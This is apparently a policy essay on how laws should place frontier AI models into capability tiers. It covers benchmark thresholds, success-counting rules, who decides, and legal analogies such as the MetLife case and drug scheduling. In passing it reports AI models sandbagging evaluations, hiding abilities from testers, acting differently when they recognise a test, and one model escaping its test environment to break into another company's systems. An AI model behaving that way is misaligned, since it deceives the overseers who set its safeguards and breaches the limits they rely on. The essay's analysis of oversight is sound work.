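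Thorough elicitation can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, according to Booz Allen, a model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. AISI has since had to tighten the security of its own tests. A statute that required hundreds of small developers to run attack tests with the safeguards off would need rules on containment. It might be better to let a few well-equipped laboratories run the tests instead.

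Leaked questions cause the opposite error. If test questions and answers get into the training data, a model can recite them and score above its real ability. Most developers want high scores, so this usually benefits them, but under a capability override it could push a harmless model into a higher tier. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. That split would suit a regulator because developers could see what the test is like but couldn't train on most of it. The White House could have split its secret cyber benchmarks in a similar way.

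The hardest problem is that a model may do badly on purpose. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in December 2024 that several leading models sometimes deliberately underperformed in experiments that gave them a reason to. Other researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to hide a particular ability from testers. Models also often recognise that they are being tested, and Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the model saying so. A model that behaves differently when it notices a test may produce misleading results even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

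A law should therefore give a low score less weight than a high one, although none of this shows that sandbagging has distorted an official result. A capability override needs only a high score, which is more trustworthy once testers have ruled out leaks and chance. Rebutting a presumption, as the EU allows, depends on low scores, so a regulator should be much more demanding about how the developer obtained them.

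### One success or sixteen in a row

The meaning of "80%" also depends on how the testers count successes. Kelly and colleagues put each question to each model six times and grouped the questions in fours, each group being slightly different versions of the same task. They could then calculate how often a model would succeed at least once in four tries, how often it would succeed on all four, and how often it would get all four versions right on all four tries, which takes sixteen correct answers. An 80% threshold would sort their 18 models very differently under each measure.

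| What counts as success | Models at 80% or above |
|---|---|
| At least one correct answer in four tries | 18 |
| A correct answer on a single try | 16 |
| Four correct answers in four tries | 14 |
| Sixteen correct answers across four versions | 5 |

Under the strictest rule, Gemini 4 Carbon scored above the threshold at 80.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored below it at 79.1%. Each score has a margin of error of 6.4 points, so the study gives no good reason to treat the two models differently.

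Kelly and colleagues favour the strict count because businesses need software that works every time, but an attacker can often make do with software that is much less reliable. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, or 69%. A rule that required 80% of the steps would have kept it in the lower tier, even though it took over the whole network in three out of ten attempts. An attacker with the same 30% chance on each of five independent attempts would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of succeeding at least once.

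For most misuse, a law should count a model as capable if it succeeds at least once in a set number of tries. The main exception is an attack in which a failed try would alert defenders, who could then block further tries. AISI noted that its earlier simulated networks imposed no penalty for triggering alerts. Tests of such attacks should allow fewer tries.

The strict count should instead apply to safeguards. If a developer argues that its safeguards make a model safe, they should hold on every try and for every rewording of the request, because safeguards that fail once in sixteen tries won't stop a patient attacker.

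### Composite scores and mixed evidence

A composite index combines several tests into one number, which reduces the effect of luck. In the earlier example, a model whose true score is 75% on each of five tests has a 26% chance of reaching 80% on at least one of them, but the chance that its average reaches 80% is well below one in a thousand. An average is also harder to manipulate than a single score.

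Averages tend to hide a model's strength in a single area. Ferret's one outstanding result would be lost among four ordinary ones, as it would in the EU study's formula. A danger index can be narrower. The consultancy Booz Allen publishes a Cyber Weapon Index made up of two benchmarks, one of which tests how well a model finds vulnerabilities (Sanabria, 2026, *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*). An average of two tests would hide less of Ferret's skill than an average of five, and a rule that used the higher of the two scores would hide none of it, but luck would again have more influence on the result. The better choice for drafters is probably a separate index for each kind of harm, with enough questions in each to limit the effect of luck.

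A statute shouldn't name a privately run index. Booz Allen has already added new models to its report and replaced some of the original rankings, so a court would first have to decide which edition the legislature meant.

A law could require precautions such as better security and further testing whenever a developer cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI's own safety policy offers a useful precedent. The policy rates a model as Critical if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said that early test results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out" that level, and it strengthened its safeguards without waiting for proof. The same standard would be too loose for a ban, since a developer can almost never rule out an ability completely.

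Regulators should require more than one kind of evidence before imposing the heavier duties. A benchmark score could oblige a developer to submit the model for a realistic attack test. If the model succeeds, and a second run under corrected conditions confirms the result, it could move up a tier. Failing the attack test shouldn't automatically rule out the higher tier if other evidence, such as a real incident or a demonstration by outside researchers, suggests that the model has the capability.

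A statute can set the harm that each test must address, a duty to report every run and its settings, a right to a retest, a maximum false alarm rate, and an expiry date for each test unless the agency renews it. The pass marks, budgets and tests themselves should go into regulations or technical notices, because they need replacing far more often than legislatures act. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can handle was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised that to every 4.7 months, a rate at which the length grows nearly sixfold in a year.

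A law can't guarantee that a test measures the harm in question, or stop a model from hiding what it can do. It can punish developers who rig scores, as the Center's bill proposed, but penalties can't prevent a model from underperforming without its developer's knowledge. To catch such cases, the law has to rely on testers who keep looking after a low score, and on a way to reopen the decision about the model's tier if they find capabilities the test missed.

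## Who should decide that a model moves up, and how can the decision be challenged?

Someone has to choose the capability test, judge whether the testers tried hard enough and decide what the result means for the model's tier. A statute could give that job to the developer, a government agency, a panel of experts, a licensed private assessor or a court. The developer knows the model best but gains most from a low tier, and a court has no stake in the result but knows the least about the model. It therefore makes sense for developers to report what they find, an agency to decide on technical advice it can't easily ignore, and courts to check the agency's reasons.

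| Who decides | What it knows | What it could gain from a wrong decision | Speed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Unreleased models, training plans, internal tests | Fewer duties and an earlier release | Days | Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research |
| Agency | Several companies' results, classified intelligence | Less blame if it is too strict, political favour if it is selective | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | The Commerce Department's restrictions on Fable |
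| Expert panel | Current research, plus whatever data companies share | Protection for members' funders or former employers | Weeks or months | The EU's scientific panel, which can send alerts but not designate |
| Licensed private assessor | One client's models in depth | Repeat business | Weeks, if it already has access | The FRONTIER Act's verifiers |
| Court | What the two sides present | Very little | Days for an urgent order, years for a full case | Anthropic's draft bill, under which the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk |

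### Developers that apply their own thresholds

Many developers already make this decision voluntarily. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. But the thresholds differ. For biological weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind considers how much expected harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, and Microsoft's levels depend partly on how much training the model's user has. Two honest companies could therefore put the same model in different tiers. The EU's code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, lets each company define its own risk tiers, as long as they are measurable and include at least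 one that the model hasn't reached.

Anthropic's handling of one threshold in 2026 shows how much room for judgement a company has. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold as a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier rate. AI's contribution to research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The threshold applies if Anthropic does "observe or expect" such a doubling.

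In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

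On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about how the company expects its research to progress.

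Forecasts are a sensible basis for duties that should apply early, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic has admitted that it once noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects, and the company's redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts it had seen.

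The figure of 1.97 also shows why a law should require more than a yes or no. "Less than two" was accurate, but readers would have learned much more from the estimate and its range. A developer should have to report both, along with the best evidence against its conclusion.

Anthropic also sets the threshold and decides what follows from meeting it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report, and in November the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met it. A company may reasonably revise a voluntary policy this way, but a legal tier would do little to constrain a developer that could change the tier's threshold. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* does credit the company with voluntarily disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information.

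If a developer reports that its model has crossed the capability threshold, the law can impose the extra duties at once, since the developer has little reason to invent a result that brings it more work. If it reports that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, someone else should be able to check. A company might exaggerate its model's capabilities to impress investors, but the public loses little if such a company takes on extra safety duties.

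### Outside assessors

An outside assessor's independence depends heavily on its terms of access. In October 2026, METR published a separate review of how Anthropic's risk report dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in the review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. Even so, a veto allows a developer to suppress the most important review.

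METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That is a fair reason to keep evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator. Assessors should give the regulator their full report and publish a shorter version.

Commercial assessors have another conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill would reduce the problem by having a federal office review the auditors' work and, if necessary, demand more safeguards before issuing a permit. The FRONTIER Act would have a federal official license and oversee the assessors,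 according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. An agency could go further and assign an assessor to each developer, while still charging the developer for the work.

### Agency staff first, judges later

Many American agencies that grant licences let their staff decide first and hold a trial-like hearing only if the applicant objects. The Administrative Conference of the United States (2026), a federal body that studies how agencies work, calls the first stage "frontline" decision-making. Most cases end at that stage, which saves time, and the hearing remains available for the hard ones.

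Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, a model's benchmark score would determine its tier, but a panel of three human "AI Judges" would rule on each permit application. The agency's head would appoint the judges, the agency would assign them to cases at random, and private technical evaluators would help them. A panel could approve the application, reject it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. The developer could appeal first to a board with fixed membership, which could consider the whole question afresh, and then to the courts.

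Random selection makes it harder for a company or an official to arrange a friendly panel, but it also makes close cases a matter of luck. Suppose that 60% of a large pool of judges would reject an application. A random panel of three, deciding by majority, would reject it about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so more than a third of panels would disagree with the pool's majority. A panel of nine would reject it about 73% of the time. Larger panels help, but they need more qualified people, and the bill already provided for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to decide within 60 days.

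Mowshowitz also objected that the bill gave developers several chances to appeal, as criminal courts do for defendants. Courts do this because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, but he argued that approving a dangerous model is worse than rejecting a safe one. Jules Robins, the other reader of the bill, approved of a provision that partly addresses this objection by giving a second official inside the agency legal standing to contest decisions by its head that weren't cautious enough. A statute on tiers could similarly let such an official appeal when the agency refuses to move a model up.

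A commenter on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's essay, wanted technical experts to decide on approvals and judges to intervene only to keep the process fair. That division suits tier decisions well. It takes technical expertise to assess whether Ferret, the invented specialist in software flaws, can help an attacker, but judges know how to decide whether its developer had a chance to answer the evidence.

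Any agency would also struggle to find people who are both expert and independent. The 2024 bill barred its senior officials from owning AI stocks or having worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and restricted their lobbying for three years afterwards. Three years is a long time in this field, so such a rule would exclude people who understand current models. A strict rule for officials who decide and a looser one, with full disclosure, for advisers would exclude fewer of them.

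### Judgement where tests are silent

Experts matter most when no test is informative. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research no longer distinguished between its models, so the company had to infer its speed from other signs, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Experts can also connect facts that no benchmark combines. For example, they might notice that a criminal could pass the flaws Ferret finds to a second model that writes good exploits. Experts can also judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a careless test, and whether a new jailbreak changes the assessment.

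But experts often disagree, even about a definition as specific as Anthropic's. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed its threshold by July 15. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that the company had crossed it by early November. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. The different dates may explain part of the disagreement, but METR also found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

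Experts can also be wrong about their own work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objected that surveys like the one Anthropic relied on rarely get well-calibrated answers. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19%. Forecasters also overestimated how many novices with AI would complete the biology trial by Hong and colleagues.

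People disagree more about the chance of catastrophe than about what a model can do. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. A statute should therefore require a panel to judge what a model enables people to do, and leave the legislature to decide how much danger justifies a duty.

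The wording of the question also matters, because experts asked whether a model is "dangerous" may each interpret the word differently. A panel could instead estimate how likely a biology graduate with $20,000 would be to complete a named laboratory task within three months, with and without the model. Members would write down their estimates and reasons separately, read each other's anonymous answers, discuss them and then revise their own. This is roughly the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. It reduces the influence of whoever speaks first or has the most senior title.

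The agency can also measure how good the experts are. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, experts answer extra questions whose answers the organisers already know, and those who give accurate and informative estimates get more weight. An AI agency could ask its panel to predict government test results that it hadn't yet published. A member who confidently expected GPT-6 Astra to fail on Zero Energy, the network it broke into on every completed run, would then get less weight in the next cyber case. The method works best if the extra questions closely resemble the real one, and such questions are harder to come up with for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

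The panel should publish its criteria in advance and its reasons and vote after the decision, with sensitive details removed. The record should also include minority opinions, because they show a court where the evidence is weak and show the agency what to test next.

### Large financial firms and the MetLife case

The United States has a law that uses a size screen followed by expert judgement. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, automatically put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter rules. It also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mostly of the heads of financial regulators, which can designate insurers and other non-banks whose failure could endanger the economy. The Act lists ten considerations for the Council, such as a firm's debts and its links to other large firms, and allows any other risk-related factor the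 Council thinks appropriate. A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the members, including the Treasury Secretary.

The Council's 2012 guidance set out three stages. A firm advanced to the second stage if it had at least $50 billion in assets and exceeded any one of five other limits, such as $20 billion in outstanding debt or assets worth 15 times its equity. In the second stage, the Council studied the firm using information that was public or held by regulators. In the third, it asked the firm itself for data. The first stage only selected firms for study, much as Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to select models. The Council could also examine a firm that the first stage had missed.

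The Council designated four firms. One was MetLife, then the largest American life insurer, which entered the final stage in July 2013. The Council proposed designating it in September 2014, held a hearing, and confirmed the decision that December by nine votes to one. The dissenter was the only voting member whom the Act required to have insurance expertise.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 federal judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the designation in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. She faulted the Council's reasoning but did not find that the company was harmless. The Council had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a firm was to financial distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and considered only what would follow. It denied having changed its approach, so it could not justify the change. It also had not estimated the losses that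 MetLife's failure would cause other firms, and it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018 under a new administration, so no higher court ruled on these points.

An AI agency could easily make the same mistakes. Suppose it published guidance promising to consider how likely people were to misuse a model, then designated Ferret only because of the damage a successful attack would do. Ferret's developer could make almost the same argument as MetLife. A legislature can prevent this by stating in the statute whether the agency must estimate the likelihood of misuse and whether it must consider the cost to the developer. A sensible approach would be for the agency to base the tier on ability alone and consider cost when choosing the duties.

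The procedure also took almost three years from MetLife's entry into the final stage to the ruling, long enough for a frontier AI model to become obsolete. An insurer's balance sheet changes slowly enough for the Council's method to work, but an AI law needs a quicker first decision, with fuller argument afterwards.

### Drug scheduling

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 has such a quick route. It sorts drugs into five schedules, with the tightest controls in Schedule I, and lists eight factors to consider:

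- the drug's potential for abuse;
- scientific evidence of its effects on the body;
- the state of scientific knowledge about it;
- the history and current pattern of its abuse;
- the scope, duration and significance of that abuse;
- the risk to public health;
- its tendency to cause dependence;
- whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already controlled.

The Act doesn't say how to weigh its factors, so like the EU's Annex XIII it leaves a lot to judgement, but it splits that judgement between two departments. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department, decides after getting a scientific and medical evaluation from the Department of Health and Human Services. The health department's scientific and medical findings bind the DEA, and if it recommends against controlling a drug, the DEA generally can't control it. An AI law could give a technical body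 such as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, the same power over findings about what a model can do. An official who wanted to punish a company by moving its model up a tier would then need the testers' cooperation.

When a new drug spreads quickly, the DEA can put it in Schedule I temporarily to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The agency has to consider only the three factors about patterns of abuse, the scope of abuse and public health, and must give 30 days' notice. The order lasts two years and can be extended for a third while the full procedure continues. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power, rejecting the argument that Congress had given away too much of its authority.

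The AI equivalent would be a short list of urgent questions, such as whether the model can carry out a serious attack and whether people outside the company can use it. But temporary controls can last much longer than planned. In February 2018, the DEA temporarily listed a class of fentanyl-like substances, defined by chemical structure. Congress repeatedly extended the order and made the controls permanent in July 2025. The class covered substances that nobody had tested, including some that might prove harmless. A temporary AI tier that covered every model distilled from a dangerous one would raise the same problem.

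A court can reject an agency's reasons for scheduling a drug without deciding which schedule the drug belongs in. The DEA put MDMA in Schedule I in 1986, treating the lack of approval by the Food and Drug Administration as proof that it had no accepted medical use. A federal appeals court rejected that reasoning the next year in *Grinspoon v. DEA*. The DEA reconsidered, gave different reasons and put MDMA back in Schedule I in 1988. A developer that wins a court challenge to its model's tier may likewise see the regulator return the model to that tier within months, with a better explanation.

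### Notice, delegation and reasons

American courts would examine an AI designation on several grounds, including due process, which requires the government to give fair notice of what the law demands before punishing anyone for disobeying it. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside penalties against broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its indecency policy only after the broadcasts. A vague criterion that applies automatically is open to the same objection, but a designation largely avoids it because it takes effect only on notice.

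Secret criteria, which the Cato Institute criticised in the cases of Fable and GPT-5.6, are harder to defend. A company can keep some right to respond even when national security is at stake. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a naval site, and a federal appeals court ruled that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Under that reasoning, an AI agency could keep its test questions secret but should tell the developer which ability it found and share the unclassified results.

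Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lacking one since 1935, so a clause that named the harms and listed some factors would very probably survive. Tiers that an agency created under an old, general statute would be more likely to be struck down, because in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court required clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court accepted a private company's part in running a telephone subsidy because the agency kept control of the decisions, so a private assessor's finding should go to an official who can reject it.

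A developer's best chance of overturning the decision will usually be to challenge the agency's reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence or, as in MetLife's case, departed from its own guidance without explanation. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges also decide for themselves what an ambiguous word like "frontier" means. They still defer more to the agency on technical findings, especially scientific predictions. The agency's decision is therefore more likely to survive if the statute defines the legal test clearly and leaves the agency to find the facts.

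Congress can also remove this review, and has done so for most export control decisions. A company in Anthropic's position in June 2026 would have had to argue that the Commerce Department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, which is much harder than showing that the department's reasons were poor.

In Europe, a provider can challenge the Commission's designation before the EU's General Court, normally within about two months. The duties that come with designation still apply during the case unless the court suspends them. Cases under the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on the largest online platforms, suggest how such challenges might go. In 2025 the court upheld the Commission's designations of Zalando and Amazon, but it annulled the fees that Meta and TikTok had to pay, because the Commission had set its method of counting users in the wrong type of legal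 act. If the Commission adopts a formula for high-impact capabilities, it will need to choose suitable benchmarks and set the formula out in the correct type of legal act.

### Models that change tier partway

A statute also has to deal with models that meet the criteria for the higher tier during training. The halt that the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill required could be expensive. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 rates, a cluster able to do 10^25 operations in a week costs about $7 million a week, so leaving it idle during a 60-day permit decision would cost about $60 million. It would usually be better to let training continue under interim duties, such as stronger protection against theft, frequent tests and a ban on release. The agency could still order a halt if the danger came from training itself, for example because the model was trying to escape its test environment.

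After release, the right response depends on how people get the model. If Ferret's developer sells access through its own servers, the agency can require new safeguards within days and give customers time to adapt. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw them. The agency could still require the developer to warn software makers, share what it knows about the model's abilities and hold back stronger versions. The agency should not fine the developer for releasing Ferret lawfully, before anyone knew what it could do. But a permanent exemption for existing models, like the one in the 2024 bill, would be a mistake, because better prompts and tools can make an old model dangerous.

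Interim status should start quickly and end by default. In an emergency, Dodd-Frank lets the Council skip the usual notice and hearing if delay would threaten financial stability. The Council must then tell the firm within 24 hours and, if the firm asks for a hearing, hold one within about two weeks. An AI agency could likewise impose temporary precautions based on one convincing test, hear the developer soon afterwards and lift the precautions after, say, 90 days unless it had made a full decision.

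The procedure can be simpler when the duties are light. The Institute for Law & AI advised California's working group that different policies merit different criteria for inclusion, and the same is true of safeguards for developers. A developer needs a hearing before being ordered to stop selling a product, but hardly needs one before being required to publish a safety framework.

A model also needs a way to return to a lower tier. Dodd-Frank requires the Council to review each designation every year, and GE Capital, a lender designated in 2013, had its designation removed in 2016 after selling most of its business. Drug law shows how long a challenge can take when the burden falls on those who want looser controls. In 1972, campaigners petitioned to move cannabis out of Schedule I, and the courts finally upheld the government's refusal in 1994.

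A developer can't shrink a finished model the way GE Capital shrank its balance sheet, so there must be other grounds for moving it down. A retest might show that the original score came from leaked questions. Software makers might have fixed the kinds of flaw that Ferret finds, or equally capable tools might be so widely available that controlling Ferret no longer protects anyone. The release of better models would not be enough on its own.
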